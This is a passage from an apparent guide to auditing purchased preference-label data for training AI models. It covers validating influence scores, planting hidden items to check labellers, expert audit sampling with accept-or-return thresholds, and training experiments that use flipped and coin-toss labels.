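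In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence scores against retraining. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical feature, confirmed that a model trained without those sentences handled the feature worse, and tested whether the scores would have identified the removed sentences. The scores usually favoured relevant sentences, but how well they did varied by feature. For one feature, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it, but for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a simple word search found them every time. The models were small, the data was ordinary text, and each model was trained with only one seed, which is a limitation because influence scores are sensitive to randomness in training.

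*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a check that involved training 270 small models with different groups of data removed, but warns that the check does not show that influence scores predict the size of an effect. A buyer can reasonably use the scores to choose which labels people should reread, but not to set a supplier's pay.

### A plan for 50,000 preference pairs

Suppose 50 people will label 1,000 pairs each, for $500,000 in total, and an expert's judgement costs $30 a pair. The buyer first writes down what the labels should record and has experts test the instructions on a few dozen pairs. The contract should require an anonymous labeler ID and a timestamp for every label. The buyer can then check whether errors cluster in certain people or late in a shift, as they might if Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that working conditions affect labels.

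Each labeller also gets 40 hidden items and 40 repeated pairs in reversed order, which adds 8% to the work. A careful labeller who gets 98% of hidden items right will almost never score below 36 out of 40, while one who guesses on 40% of items will do so about 92% of the time. Forty repeats are too few to detect occasional guessing by one person, but the 2,000 repeats from all labellers give a good estimate of how consistent the group is.

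After delivery and before payment, experts review 400 random pairs without seeing the recorded labels. Two judge each pair and a third settles disagreements, which costs about $26,000. They should be able to mark a pair as having no clear answer, and the buyer should report those pairs separately. If the contract allows 15% errors, the buyer could act on the count as follows:

| Errors in 400 | Likely range | Decision |
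|---|---|---|
| 44 | 8% to 14% | Accept |
| 60 | 11.5% to 18.5% | Review 800 more, which narrows the margin to 2 points |
| 80 | 16% to 24% | Return for correction |

Rare but dangerous subjects need their own sample. If 2% of the pairs concern safety, the sample of 400 will include only about eight of them. The buyer could review 300 more safety pairs and return the whole category if there are more than a few serious errors. An independent reward model, like the one in *When Data is the Algorithm*, can also cheaply flag pairs in which it scores the rejected response above the preferred one. Experts can reread some of the flagged pairs but should exclude them from the estimated error rate.

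The buyer can then test whether label errors would visibly affect the trained model by training on 5,000 pairs and on 10,000, with several seeds. According to the formula for random flips, correcting a 15% error rate helps about as much as doubling the number of pairs. If doubling the data makes no visible difference, correcting random errors in the 5,000 probably won't either, and the buyer can save the cost of relabelling them.

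If doubling does help, experts relabel the 5,000 pairs for $150,000. This is worth the cost mainly for a buyer who expects to order again. The buyer trains on four versions of the labels: the supplier's, the experts', the experts' with 10% flipped, and labels chosen by coin toss. With two base models and four seeds, this takes 32 runs after tuning. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, four seeds are enough to detect a difference of about 2 points on each base model. The buyer keeps the pairs from the audit out of training and uses them to test the reward models. Outside judges compare the policies.

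The audit and the training runs may still point in different directions:

| Audit | Training result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | No gain over the base model | The model had little to learn from these pairs, or the test was insensitive | Pay the supplier, then try harder prompts or responses from the current model |
| Few errors | Lower score | The settings were poor, or the test rewards something the labels were not meant to record | Retune, and compare the instructions with the test |
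| Many errors | Clear gain, also with coin-toss labels | The gain did not come from the labels | Return the labels |
| Many errors | Clear gain, but none with coin-toss labels | The labels are right often enough to help | Ask for corrections, starting with any systematic errors |

Payment should depend on the audit, because the supplier controls the labels but not the buyer's base model or training settings. The training results are more useful for deciding what to order next.

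The harm measured in training can also differ from what the audit's error rate would suggest. If experts found 15% errors but the supplier's labels did only as much harm as 5% random flips, the mistakes may be concentrated on pairs where the choice hardly matters. If experts found 5% errors but the harm matched 15% random flips, the buyer should look for a pattern in the errors that the model could have learned, such as a preference for longer responses. If labellers pass the hidden items but the audit finds many errors, they are probably paying attention and either misunderstanding the instructions or struggling with the hard pairs. Rewriting the instructions and giving the hardest pairs to experts would then help more than replacing the labellers.
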